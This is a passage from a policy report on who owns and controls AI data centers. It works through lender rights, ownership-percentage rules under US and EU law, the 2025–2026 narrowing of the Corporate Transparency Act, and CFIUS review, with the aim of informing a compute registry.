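| Title | The joint venture, 80 percent owned by Blue Owl funds | VCI Asset Holdings 2 LLC |
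| Accounting | Not Meta, which reports only its stake | SpaceX, reportedly |
| Economic risk | Meta for much of it, through rent and the guarantee; the owners and bondholders for the rest | SpaceX for the rent; Valor's investors and then the lenders for losses beyond it |
| Physical access | Meta, as property manager and tenant | SpaceX, through xAI (inferred) |
| Power to switch machines off | Meta (inferred) | SpaceX, through xAI (inferred) |

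The last two rows matter most in an emergency, and the first matters more for tracing the chips after the lease ends in 2031. The Abilene campus would also need separate answers for the buildings and the chips, because Oracle rents the buildings from a joint venture and reportedly owns the chips inside them.

### How a lender can take control

A loan agreement can give a lender influence over the borrower long before a default, even though the lender owns no shares and has no shareholder vote. The borrower commonly needs the lender's consent to sell the site, replace the operator or change the main lease, and it must send the lender regular reports.

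Lenders to CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, have tied themselves closely to particular customers. The investor newsletter *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that specific customer contracts secure every loan of one type that the company has filed, and that the lenders get paid first from each deal's cash. One of the agreements names OpenAI in a "cash trap", a clause that typically withholds money from the borrower when something goes wrong. CoreWeave would have reason to consult its lenders before dropping such a customer, even if it had never missed a payment.

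If the borrower defaults, pledged shares give the lender the quickest route to control. In Ohio, the holding company would pledge its shares in the project company that owns the building, and would keep voting them while the loan is in good standing. After a default, the lender can typically vote the shares itself and replace the project company's managers, then sell the shares or bid for them, often without going to court. The deed and the permits would not show the change, just as they would not show a sale of the Ohio fund's stake.

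Step-in rights let a lender keep a contract in force without taking over the project company. The lender signs a direct agreement with, for example, the cloud company that operates the site. The cloud company promises to tell the lender if the project company breaches the operating contract, and to wait while the lender pays the arrears or appoints someone to perform in the project company's place. The lender may also have the right to replace an operator that performs badly with a new company, which brings its own staff and keys, while the owner on record stays the same. Most lenders would rather not run a data center, so they use these rights to keep the tenant paying until they find a buyer.

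Foreclosure on the building itself is slower and more visible. In Ohio a lender must go through a court, while Texas allows a sale without one if the loan documents provide for it. The buyer, who may be the lender, receives a new deed. A large tenant usually has a non-disturbance agreement that requires the new owner to honor its lease, so the tenant stays and pays rent to the new owner. The building's lender has no claim on chips that belong to another company. A lender to that company could take the chips, but would need access to the building to remove them.

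At Hyperion, the borrower is Beignet Investor, a holding company connected with the Blue Owl side of the venture. Neither Meta's announcement nor its account of the venture in the quarterly report describes what the bondholders could do after a default. If they hold a pledge over Beignet Investor's shares or its stake in the venture, they could gain control of 80 percent of the venture.

### When a foreign lender or landlord matters

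A foreign bank that holds a tenth of a loan to a healthy borrower has little influence over a data center. The bank matters more if it can decide a lender vote, if it receives reports about tenants or security, or if the borrower is close to default. It also matters whether the bank may keep the site after foreclosure or must sell it to a buyer that meets set conditions.

A lender's control is hard to see in a large loan because many lenders share the loan and trade their portions. Suppose the Ohio building has a $1.2 billion loan, and the public record names the American bank that acts as agent for the lenders. A foreign fund then buys $650 million of the loan, or 54 percent. Loan agreements commonly let lenders with more than half of the debt instruct the agent, so the fund could decide whether to forgive a breach or enforce the pledge. A registry that recorded only the agent would show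 an American bank before and after the purchase. CFIUS has its own rules on when a loan or a lease counts as a foreign investment.

How soon the government should worry about a foreign owner depends on the type of lease. The landlord of a fully serviced building has staff beside the machines from the first day. A foreign owner of the Ohio land would have far less opportunity to interfere, unless the developer defaulted or the lease gave the owner unusual rights to enter. A foreign owner of the chips might have no access for five years and then receive the whole cluster.

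## How ownership shares and control are calculated

If a registry form asks each investor only for its percentage share of a data center, the answers may not be comparable, because laws measure stakes held through other companies in several ways. In a hypothetical chain, a sovereign fund owns 60 percent of a holding company, M. M owns 50 percent of a joint venture, J, and J owns 80 percent of the project company that holds the data center. Votes and profits are proportional to shares at every link. Depending on the rule, the fund's stake in the project company is 24, 40, 60 or 100 percent.

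### Multiplying the shares

The simplest method multiplies the shares at each link:

indirect share = 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.24, or 24 percent

This figure measures the fund's share of the money paid out. If the project company pays out $100 and the companies above it pass everything on, the fund receives $24. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US telecom companies, measures foreign equity this way. The FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020) calls for "successive multiplication of the equity percentages for each link", even if one link is a controlling stake.

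The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), an anti-money-laundering law, also calculates indirect ownership by multiplying the stakes along a chain. Under its Article 52, *Beneficial ownership through ownership interest*, a person whose total share of a company is 25 percent or more is a beneficial owner. If a person holds stakes through several chains, the results for each chain are added together. If the fund also bought 2 percent of the project company directly, its total would rise from 24 to 26 percent. These rules apply from July 10, 2027, according to Lexgo's *European Union* (2026), a legal news item.

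In the original chain, the fund's stake in the project company is 24 percent, one point below the European threshold. If J owned 84 percent of the project company instead of 80, the fund's stake would be 25.2 percent, above the threshold, though the fund would have no more control over the site. A separate European rule, *Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure*, covers chains that combine ownership at one layer with control at another. J controls the project company through its 80 percent stake, and the fund's share of J is 30 percent (0.60 × 0.50), so this rule would probably count the fund's stake even though it falls below the threshold when multiplied through the whole chain.

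JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* calls multiplying ownership shares a significant change. German practice, for example, has required more than 50 percent at every level and has not allowed multiplication, according to Deloitte Legal. M owns exactly half of J, so the fund would not count as an owner under that approach.

### Counting a majority as the whole

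Multiplying ownership shares can understate an investor's power. A shareholder with 60 percent of the votes in M can usually choose its whole board, not just 60 percent of it. Several US rules therefore treat a large enough stake as if it were 100 percent.

The strictest example comes from sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the US property of people and companies that it names. The freeze extends to any company in which they own, "whether individually or in the aggregate, a 50 percent or greater interest". The wording is from *Entities owned by one or more persons whose property*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agency rules. OFAC tests an indirect stake one link at a time:

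owned = yes, if every link is 50 percent or more

All three links meet the 50 percent threshold, so if OFAC sanctioned the fund, it would treat the project company as owned by the fund and freeze all of the company's US property. The result of this test can differ widely from the multiplied share. A chain of three 50 percent links passes with a multiplied share of 12.5 percent, while a 49 percent link followed by two 100 percent links fails with a multiplied share of 49 percent.

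The Commerce Department's BIS modeled its Affiliates Rule on this test, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The rule extends export restrictions to foreign companies in which blacklisted parties own 50 percent or more. It excludes US companies, so it would not cover a project company organized in Ohio. BIS has suspended the rule through January 10, 2027, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports.

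For votes, the FCC combines the two methods. It multiplies the percentages along the chain, but first treats any link of 50 percent or more, or any link that gives actual control, "as if it were a 100 percent interest". In the FCC's example, an investor owns 30 percent of a company that owns 70 percent of another, so the investor has 30 percent of the votes in the second company instead of 21. Every link in the invented chain is at least 50 percent, so under one FCC rule the sovereign fund has 24 percent of the equity in the project company and 100 percent of the votes.

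M owns exactly half of J in the example because rules differ on how to treat a 50 percent stake. In Treasury's rules on US investment abroad, *Parent* (2024) sets the threshold for being a parent at more than 50 percent. A companion section, *Controlled foreign entity* (2024), attributes a subsidiary's holdings to its parent in full but multiplies the ownership percentages where there is no parent link. Those rules measure Americans' stakes in foreign companies, but the arithmetic works on any ownership chain. The fund is M's parent, so it is credited with M's whole 50 percent of J. M is not J's parent, so the fund's share of the project company is 0.50 × 0.80, or 40 percent. If M bought one more percent of J, it would become J's parent and the fund's share would rise to 80 percent.

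### The CFIUS calculation

CFIUS uses a two-step calculation to decide when parties must notify it of a deal involving a foreign government. The calculation applies only to certain sensitive kinds of US business, and the project company is assumed here to be one. Under *Mandatory declarations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the parties must file if a foreign buyer acquires a "substantial interest" in the business and a single foreign state has a substantial interest in the buyer. *Substantial interest* defines the term as at least 25 percent of the votes in the US business for the buyer, and at least 49 percent of the votes in the buyer for the foreign state.

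J, the buyer, counts as foreign if a foreign investor controls it. M, a foreign investor, probably does, because it holds half the votes and can block any decision. J's 80 percent share is well above the first threshold.

For the second line, CFIUS's rule is that "any interest of a parent will be deemed to be a 100 percent interest". Under CFIUS's definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone with at least 50 percent of a company's votes is its parent, so M qualifies. In the rule's example, a government owns 75 percent of a company that owns 51 percent of the buyer. The government is treated as owning 75 percent of the buyer, rather than the 38.25 percent that multiplying the two shares would give.

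The result for J depends on the fund's legal status. If the fund is part of the government, the state owns 60 percent of M and, following that example, 60 percent of J. If the fund is a separate company that the state wholly owns, it is M's parent and its 60 percent of M counts as 100 percent, so the state has 100 percent of J. The parties must file either way, because both figures exceed 49 percent.

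The two readings would lead to different answers if M owned 49 percent of J and was not its parent. The state's share of J would be 29.4 percent (0.60 × 0.49) under the first reading and exactly 49 percent, which is enough, under the second. If J still counted as foreign, the duty to file would depend on whether the fund was a government agency or a state-owned company, which an outsider may not be able to tell.

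### If J is a fund with an American general partner

Now suppose J is an investment fund run by an independent American general partner. M is a limited partner that supplied half the money but has no vote. A foreign state has a substantial interest in such a fund only if it holds "49 percent or more of the interest in the general partner". Neither M nor the sovereign fund owns any of the general partner, so the state's figure for J falls from 60 or 100 percent to zero. The sovereign fund can still expect 24 percent of the project company's profits, before the general partner's fees.

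This rule applies only if the general partner actually runs the fund. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) adds that a general partner does not lose that role by hiring an outside manager.

M may also still count as J's parent, because a right to half the profits is enough under the general definition. It would then be unclear whether J's stake in the project company counts as M's. A filing exemption removes most of this doubt. It covers a fund managed solely by a general partner that is not a foreign person, as long as any foreign limited partner on the fund's committees stays within set limits.

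Other methods handle the same change differently. The FCC treats a limited partner's voting share as equal to its equity share if the partnership agreement "insulates" it from management, so M would be credited with 50 percent of J's votes. Without insulation, M would be credited with J's whole voting interest in the project company. The sanctions rule is based on ownership, so presumably M's half of J would still count and a sanctioned fund would gain nothing from having an American general partner.

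### Control at any percentage

Control is a separate test, based on who can make decisions, whatever their share. CFIUS rules in the Code of Federal Regulations define *control* as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", even if the holder never uses it. Those matters include selling or leasing the main assets, moving or closing facilities, approving the budget, signing or ending significant contracts, and appointing senior managers.

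The examples in the rule show that the percentage may matter little. A foreign fund with 7 percent of the shares controls a company if it can terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 9 percent also has control if it can veto important matters such as the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 percent, one of seven board seats and only standard minority protections does not have control, nor does an investor with 20 percent that has irrevocably agreed to stay passive.

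The sovereign fund with 5 percent of the equity in the Ohio building might have a veto over the choice of operator. CFIUS could well treat that veto as control, because the operating contract is probably significant. A veto only over the sale of the whole building would not by itself count as control, because the standard protections include a veto over the sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets.

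Similar rights could give M control of J even though J's general partner is American. In another CFIUS example, two limited partners can each veto a fund's major investments and choose its representatives on company boards, so they and the general partner all have control. If M had such rights in a side letter, being a limited partner would not keep it out of a CFIUS review.

The European definition, *Beneficial ownership through control* (2024), describes control as the ability to exercise "significant influence and impose relevant decisions" and applies it at each level of the ownership chain. Neither definition provides a formula for calculating control. An official would need the contracts as well as the list of shareholders, and two officials might interpret the same contract differently.

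### Adding several owners together

In the last version of the example, three investors each own 9 percent of the project company directly, and the same foreign state controls all three. Each investor's share is below 10 percent, but together they own 27 percent.

Rules differ on whose stakes to add. The FCC adds the stakes of all foreign holders, whatever their country. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) adds a 6 percent holder and a 4 percent holder to reach 10 percent foreign ownership. Another FCC section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires approval when foreign holders together own more than 25 percent of a US parent that controls a telecom licensee. If the project company were such a parent, the three investors' combined 27 percent would exceed that threshold. OFAC adds the stakes of all sanctioned owners, whether or not they work together, but 27 percent is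 well below its 50 percent threshold.

CFIUS's rule on critical technology, in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats foreign investors as a group whose "individual holdings are aggregated" if they are related, have agreed to act together or answer to the same government. Private investors would not form a group just because they came from the same country. The rule's 25 percent threshold applies to votes in the buyer, so three investors controlled by the same government, each with 9 percent of the votes, would cross it together.

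The substantial-interest rule adds together one state's stakes in a single buyer, but it doesn't say whether to combine stakes when several buyers linked to the same state invest directly in the US business. CFIUS could argue that these buyers count as one, because its definition of a foreign government includes the government's agencies and instrumentalities.

CFIUS can also find that the three have joint control. In one of its examples, five unrelated foreign investors share half of a company's votes equally, and they control the company if they vote as a block under an informal arrangement, but not otherwise. CFIUS also considers whether the same state controls the investors. The total of 27 percent is therefore only a starting point for determining control.

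### What the percentages measure

The same percentage can refer to shares in the data center's owner, in the buyer or in a company far above both in the ownership chain. Some thresholds only determine who must be named on a form. For example, federal regulations require CFIUS declarations about real estate to name shareholders with more than 5 percent of a publicly traded ultimate parent. Crossing other thresholds can get a deal blocked or a company's property frozen. The table also includes the Corporate Transparency Act, the US law on reporting who owns companies, whose scope the government has since narrowed.

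| Line | Rule | Percentage of what | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | CFIUS real estate declarations | Shares in the foreign party's listed ultimate parent | The parties name the shareholder |
| 10% or less | CFIUS passive investment | Votes in the US business | A purely passive holding falls outside control review |
| 25% or more | Corporate Transparency Act | Ownership interests in the reporting company | The company reports the individual |
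| 25% or more | EU anti-money-laundering rules | Shares, votes or other ownership interests in the company | The person is a beneficial owner |
| More than 25% | FCC foreign ownership | Equity or votes in a licensee's controlling US parent, all foreign holders together | The company needs approval |
| 25% or more | CFIUS substantial interest, first step | Votes in the US business | Counts toward a compulsory filing |
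| 25% or more | CFIUS critical technology | Votes in the buyer, or interest in its general partner | The holder counts in the export-license test for a filing |
| 49% or more | CFIUS substantial interest, second step | One state's votes in the buyer, or its interest in the general partner | With the first step, the parties must file |
| 50% or more | CFIUS parent | Votes, profits or assets on dissolution | The parent's stake counts as 100% |
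| 50% or more | Treasury sanctions | Ownership of the company, all sanctioned owners together | The freeze extends to the company |
| 50% or more | BIS Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Ownership of a foreign company, all covered owners together | Export restrictions extend to the company |
| More than 50% | Treasury outbound investment | Votes in the company or on its board | The investor is a parent |

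The last row may change. Treasury has proposed new *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) that would keep some of the current definitions.

### Why a state is not a beneficial owner

Under both the European rules and the Corporate Transparency Act, a beneficial owner is an individual (a "natural person" in the European rules). This definition suits a company whose owner has hidden behind a cousin or a shell company, because tracing the chain of ownership far enough should lead to a person. It doesn't suit a company owned by a sovereign fund, because that chain leads to a state, and no individual owns 25 percent of a state.

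Some sovereign funds have no shares because a law or decree created them, so there may be no percentage at the top of the ownership chain to multiply. When an entity's ownership cannot sensibly be calculated, the European Union treats the people who control it by other means as its beneficial owners. For a sovereign fund, these might be its chair, a finance minister or a ruler. If a new chair takes over, the company would have to report a different beneficial owner even though the same state still controls the fund. Naming a ruler could also leave it unclear whether the money belongs to the state or to the ruler's family.

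CFIUS avoids this problem because its definition of a foreign person includes governments, so the chain can end with a state. The definition also does not require a specific ownership percentage. In one CFIUS example, a company is a foreign person simply because a law gives a foreign state the right to appoint the company's directors.

### How low the line should be

Low thresholds catch investors who have real influence without a large stake. In 2020, the U.S. Treasury refused a commenter's request to raise the threshold in the critical-technology rule from 25 to 50 percent, because holders below 50 percent could still have significant influence over the business. The European Commission may set a lower threshold for high-risk types of company, normally no higher than 15 percent. Even under the Affiliates Rule, the Code of Federal Regulations advises exporters to be cautious when a blacklisted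 party has a significant stake of less than 50 percent.

A low reporting threshold also lets officials add stakes together. If a form asked only for owners of 10 percent or more, it would miss all three 9 percent investors, and officials could not combine their stakes. To catch three equal owners who together hold 25 percent, the form would have to ask about stakes as small as about 8.3 percent.

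The drawback of a low ownership threshold is that companies must report many more names. At most four people can each own 25 percent of a company, but up to 19 can each own more than 5 percent. If companies had to list every owner above 5 percent at each layer, there could be 19 names at the first layer and 361 at the second. Each entry also has to be updated when details change. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects reports under the Corporate Transparency Act, estimated in its cost analysis that a person has an 8.16 percent chance of changing address in a given year. At that rate, four names would produce about one change of address every three years, and 19 names about three every two years.

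Cost is a weaker objection for a compute registry than for a law that covers millions of small companies. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its 2024 thresholds, and those companies can afford lawyers. The more serious problem is that large index fund managers own more than 5 percent of many listed companies, so the same few names would appear repeatedly without revealing much about any one site. A lower threshold only for state-controlled investors would exclude most of those managers but still show all three 9 percent stakes.

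## The Corporate Transparency Act and its narrowing in 2025 and 2026

The Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) is the closest the United States has come to a national register of company owners. Congress enacted it on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto, to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). From January 2024, many project companies of the kind that hold data centers had to name the individuals behind them. Since March 2025, only companies formed abroad have had to report. A Delaware company with foreign owners can now own an entire cluster without identifying them to FinCEN.

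### Who had to report, and what

FinCEN's original rule covered any company created by filing a document with a state, such as a corporation or a limited liability company (LLC), and any foreign company registered to do business in a state. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026) puts the total at about 32 million companies.

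Each company had to name every individual who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it, and everyone with "substantial control" over it, whatever their stake. The control test covered senior officers, anyone who could appoint or remove them, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions, such as selling the main assets, taking on major debt or ending a significant contract. In Ohio, the sovereign fund with a direct 5 percent stake and a veto over the choice of operator might have met this test. If so, the report would have named whichever official decided how to use the veto, because only individuals count as beneficial owners.

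Most lenders did not count as beneficial owners, because the definition excluded creditors whose only rights were to repayment and to the loan covenants that protect it. The foreign fund that bought 54 percent of the Ohio building loan could probably have been left out of the report for that reason, at least until a default.

For each individual, the company gave a full legal name, date of birth, home address and passport or driver's license number, with an image of the document. It also gave its own names, address, place of formation and tax number. Companies formed or registered from 2024 onward also had to report their "company applicants", the people who filed the formation or registration papers or directed the filing. The form had no field for the size of an owner's stake or for any intermediate companies through which it was held, so an official could not tell from the form whether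 a beneficial owner held 26 percent of a chip company or all of it.

Companies that existed at the start of 2024 had a year to file, those formed or registered during 2024 had 90 days, and later ones had 30 days. Companies also had 30 days to report any change in the details they had filed, such as a new 25 percent owner. Court orders interrupted this timetable in December 2024, and FinCEN eventually moved most deadlines to March 21, 2025, as it explained in its *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025).

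The public could never read the database. Federal agencies could search it for national security, intelligence or law enforcement work. State and local police needed a court's authorization, foreign governments had to ask through a federal agency, and a bank could look up a customer only with the customer's consent. When FinCEN first proposed its access rules, 42 attorneys general objected that the limits would impede state and local investigations, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Coalition of Attorneys General Urge Federal Treasury Bureau*. BIS does national security work, so it could probably have searched the database to support a compute registry, though nobody has tested this.

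### The exemptions

The Act exempted 23 kinds of company, mostly ones that regulators already supervised or could easily find. One exemption covered large operating companies, which needed more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, a physical office there and more than $5 million of US receipts on their last federal tax return. Companies that filed a joint tax return could count the whole group's receipts, but each had to meet the employee requirement on its own. The test did not consider the value of a company's assets, so a project company with a $6 billion building and no employees would fail it.

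A subsidiary of an exempt company was usually exempt, but only if exempt companies owned or controlled all of the subsidiary's ownership interests. An outside investor with even a small stake could end the exemption. Subsidiaries of some kinds of exempt company, including pooled investment vehicles (the legal term for most investment funds), did not qualify for this exemption.

A fund was exempt if certain financial firms, such as a bank, a broker or an adviser registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), ran or advised it and the fund's name appeared on the adviser's Form ADV. A foreign fund that met these conditions and registered in a state still had to report the individual with the greatest authority over its strategy.

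Exempt companies did not have to tell FinCEN that they were exempt. An official who searched for a data center's owner and found nothing therefore could not tell from the search alone whether the company was exempt or had ignored the law.

### From 32 million companies to 20,000

The Act lets the Treasury Secretary, with the written agreement of the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, exempt additional classes of companies if their reports "would not serve the public interest" and would not be highly useful to security and law enforcement agencies. On March 26, 2025, FinCEN used this power in an interim rule to exempt every company formed in the United States. It used a broader power in the Bank Secrecy Act to excuse foreign companies from naming any owner who was a US person.

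About 20,000 companies still had to report, roughly 0.06 percent of the original 32 million. FinCEN printed the figure as 0.6 percent, apparently by misplacing the decimal point.

The final rule took effect on August 14, 2026, and made these exemptions permanent, although a later Treasury could still change them. A company must now report only if it was formed under foreign law, has registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction, and does not qualify for another exemption. It must name its non-US beneficial owners. If all its beneficial owners are US persons, it still files a report about itself but names no owners. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) added an exemption that frees foreign companies from naming company applicants who are US persons. US persons also no longer have to update the information behind a FinCEN identifier,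 a number that an individual can obtain and give to companies instead of personal details.

Foreign funds kept the special treatment they had under the interim rule. A foreign pooled vehicle that would otherwise be exempt reports one non-US individual with substantial control, if there is one, but not its investors. If there are several such individuals, it reports the one with "the greatest authority over the strategic management of the entity", as quoted in McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026).

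FinCEN also plans to delete much of the information it has already collected. It will do this once, by finding and removing records linked to a US passport or driver's license and records of domestic companies. US persons' details in filings made after February 10, 2027, will stay in the database. FinCEN will post a notice when it has finished but will not confirm individual deletions.

The plan appears to cover some foreign owners as well. Morrison Foerster says the plan targets information that nobody would have had to file if the final rule had applied from the start. That would include information about a foreign investor in a Delaware company's 2024 report, so the government may also lose its record of the link between that investor and the company.

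### Three entities under three rules

Suppose a giant cloud company holds a data center campus through a wholly owned Delaware subsidiary. The parent, which is listed on a stock exchange, was exempt because it already reports to the SEC. The subsidiary shared that exemption even if it had no employees, so it never had to report under any version of the rule.

The Ohio project company that owns the building would have had to report in 2024. It had no employees, and an investment fund owned 90 percent of the joint venture above it, so neither the large-company exemption nor the subsidiary exemption applied. The report would have named executives at the developer and probably people at the fund's general partner who could block a sale. But the original rule let a company name an exempt fund instead of any individual who was a beneficial owner only through that fund. The report would therefore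 not have named the sovereign fund that supplied a quarter of the equity through the feeder fund, even when the Act applied most broadly. Since March 2025, the project company has not had to report.

Meta announced the Hyperion joint venture in October 2025, when domestic companies were already exempt. Abilene DC 1, LLC appeared in Texas records by December 2024, before the exemption, and may well have had to report. Outsiders cannot check whether it filed a report, and any report it did file is probably due for deletion.

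Suppose a Cayman Islands fund with an SEC-registered adviser registers to do business in Texas. Under the original rule, it would have reported the person with the most authority over its strategy, even if that was a US person. It now reports a non-US person or no one. A foreign fund that does not meet the conditions for pooled vehicles must usually report all its non-US beneficial owners, like any other foreign company. A fund that does not register in a state has never had to report, and merely owning shares in an American company does not normally require registration.

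| Entity | Original rule, January 2024 | Interim rule, March 26, 2025 | Final rule, August 14, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's wholly owned subsidiary | No report | No report | No report |
| Delaware project company of a developer and a fund, no employees | Owners and people in control | No report | No report |
| The same project company formed in Luxembourg and registered in Ohio | Owners and people in control | Only those who are not US persons | Only those who are not US persons |
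| Foreign pooled vehicle registered in a state | One person in control | One non-US person in control, if any | One non-US person in control, if any |
| Foreign fund not registered in any state | No report | No report | No report |

### How a foreign investor falls outside

A foreign investor can avoid the reporting duty by forming a Delaware company, because the rule depends on where a company was formed. Suppose a sovereign fund sets up a Delaware LLC to buy $500 million of chips and owns it through a Luxembourg holding company. The LLC is exempt because it was created by a filing with Delaware's secretary of state. The Luxembourg company is foreign, but it normally doesn't have to register in the United States if all it does there is own the LLC. Neither company files a report, and neither does the sovereign fund.

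If the Luxembourg company had bought the chips itself and registered in Ohio to run them, it would have had to name the foreign individuals who controlled it. The investor chooses between these structures, and forming the LLC costs a few hundred dollars. Bisanz and colleagues describe domestic companies as exempt "regardless of size, structure, or ownership", which includes a company wholly owned by a foreign state. But a Luxembourg company owned entirely by Americans must still file a report if it registers in Ohio.

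### Treasury's reasons and the critics' answer

Treasury's main argument was cost. FinCEN had estimated that companies would spend $21.7 billion on initial reports in the first year, and it expected the interim rule to save about $9 billion a year. It noted that most domestic companies without an exemption were small businesses, and that nearly all small businesses are legitimate. Banks would still ask corporate customers about their owners. FinCEN considered foreign companies riskier and thought regulating them burdened Americans less.

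FinCEN acknowledged that exempting domestic companies could create illicit finance risks and that it had not yet been able to quantify the value of the lost information. But by August 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the final rule as removing a burden "without compromising our national security" (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

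Critics said the exemption left almost nothing of the law in effect. *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* (Leddy, 2026) quotes Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S., an anti-corruption group, as saying that the exemption covered more than 99 percent of US companies and would frustrate investigations of drug cartels. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against financial secrecy, warned that the United States could be censured in a review by the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. Treasury answered that the Act requires it to balance useful information against the burden on business, and that it had struck that balance differently than its critics would have.

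The small-business argument is weak for AI data centers. A project company with no employees is small only if its assets are ignored. FinCEN estimated that an initial report for a company with a complex ownership structure would cost no more than $2,592.67, or about 11 hours of work, which is negligible for the owner of a billion-dollar building.

Treasury's case for continuing to cover foreign companies also undermines part of the domestic exemption. FinCEN cited the Act's exemption for inactive companies, which excludes any company that is even partly foreign-owned, as evidence that Congress worried about foreign ownership. That concern applies just as much to a foreign-owned Delaware company. Treasury could have exempted only domestic companies with no foreign owners. Millions of businesses would then have had to confirm that they had no foreign owners, but most small firms could have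 done so in minutes.

### The courts

Opponents of the Act have argued that Congress had no power to pass it. A federal court in Alabama agreed in 2024, and two Texas courts later blocked the reporting rule nationwide. The last nationwide order lapsed on February 18, 2025, less than two weeks before Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing the Act against Americans and domestic companies.

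On December 16, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the Alabama decision. Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025) reports that the court found the Act "facially regulates economic activity", so Congress could pass it under its power over interstate commerce. The court also rejected a claim that the reports were unreasonable searches. More than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to take up the issue, arguing that regulating corporations belongs to the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026).

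On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Corporate Transparency Act (Pinner, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*). That leaves the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in place, but a refusal to hear a case does not endorse the decision below, and the ruling binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The ruling is still encouraging for a compute registry, because a law limited to the owners of large data centers would more clearly regulate commerce than one that also covered small companies with little business of their own.

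In a newer lawsuit, 20 states and the District of Columbia asked a federal court in Oregon on October 27, 2026, to strike down both the interim and final rules. They argue that Congress did not authorize Treasury to exempt more than 99.9 percent of the companies the act was meant to cover, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). Delaware is one of the plaintiffs, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) shows.

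The states also want to stop the deletion while the case proceeds. They have a strong argument on this point because the Act requires FinCEN to keep ownership reports for at least five years after a company ceases to exist. But a win could come too late if FinCEN has already begun deleting records, which Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) describes as unclear. The case was still pending on November 24, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026).

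### New York's substitute

New York's LLC Transparency Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, might have filled part of the gap. But it covers only LLCs and uses the definitions of "reporting company" and "beneficial owner" in the federal Act and its regulations, as JD Supra's *The Corporate Transparency Act* explains. When Treasury removed domestic companies from the federal definition, it also removed them from New York's law. State legislators passed an amendment to separate the state definitions from the federal ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on December 19, 2025.

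New York's law now applies only to LLCs formed outside the United States that register to do business in the state. A Delaware LLC with a data center in Buffalo does not have to report, and neither does a foreign corporation or partnership. If the states win their case in Oregon, New York's law could expand again without a new vote, because its definitions follow the federal ones.

Unlike the federal Act, New York's law requires an LLC within its scope to file a statement if it claims an exemption. A compute registry could copy this rule so that officials could tell an exempt owner from one that had failed to file.

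### What a registry could reuse

Treasury may be able to collect some of the missing information without a new law. The Act is still in force, and Hunton's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026) suggests that a later administration could restore reporting for some domestic companies or particular categories of company. Companies that own large computing clusters could be one such category, though nobody is known to have proposed it. Treasury could then require a report from the Ohio project company, but not from the hyperscaler's subsidiary, because Congress wrote the subsidiary exemption into the Act.

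A registry could also borrow the Act's definition of substantial control, which includes influence over debt and major contracts. It would need to drop or narrow the exclusion for creditors to cover lenders who can replace an operator. FinCEN identifiers would let a registry name foreign individuals without storing another copy of their passports. The identifiers would work less well for Americans, who no longer have to keep their details current and whose records FinCEN intends to delete.

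Banks also generally have to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a corporate customer and one person who controls it, although exemptions apply here too. Since February 2026, FinCEN has required this only when the customer first opens an account, when the bank has reason to doubt the information, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. FinCEN must still revise the underlying rule to match the narrowed Act, and Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026) gives March 2027 as the target for a proposal. A registry could not search the banks' files, but it could require a project company to submit a copy of the ownership information it gave its construction lender.

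Most of the remaining information would have to come from new declarations. FinCEN's database is organized by company and does not connect a company to a building or its chips. Even a complete set of 2024 reports would not have shown the ownership percentage at each link in the chain or identified a sovereign fund that invested through an exempt fund. A registry would have to ask the Ohio project company for this information, and the company might first have to get the names of the fund's investors from the general partner.

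## CFIUS review of foreign investment in data centers

CFIUS already collects much of the ownership information that FinCEN never requested, but only for some data centers. A foreign investor that files a full notice with CFIUS must disclose the chain of companies above it, up to any government at the top. The President can then block the investment or order the investor to sell. CFIUS reviews deals one at a time, and only those that fit its legal definitions, so it may have detailed information about the investor in one data center and none about the owner of another nearby.

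### Whether CFIUS can review the deal

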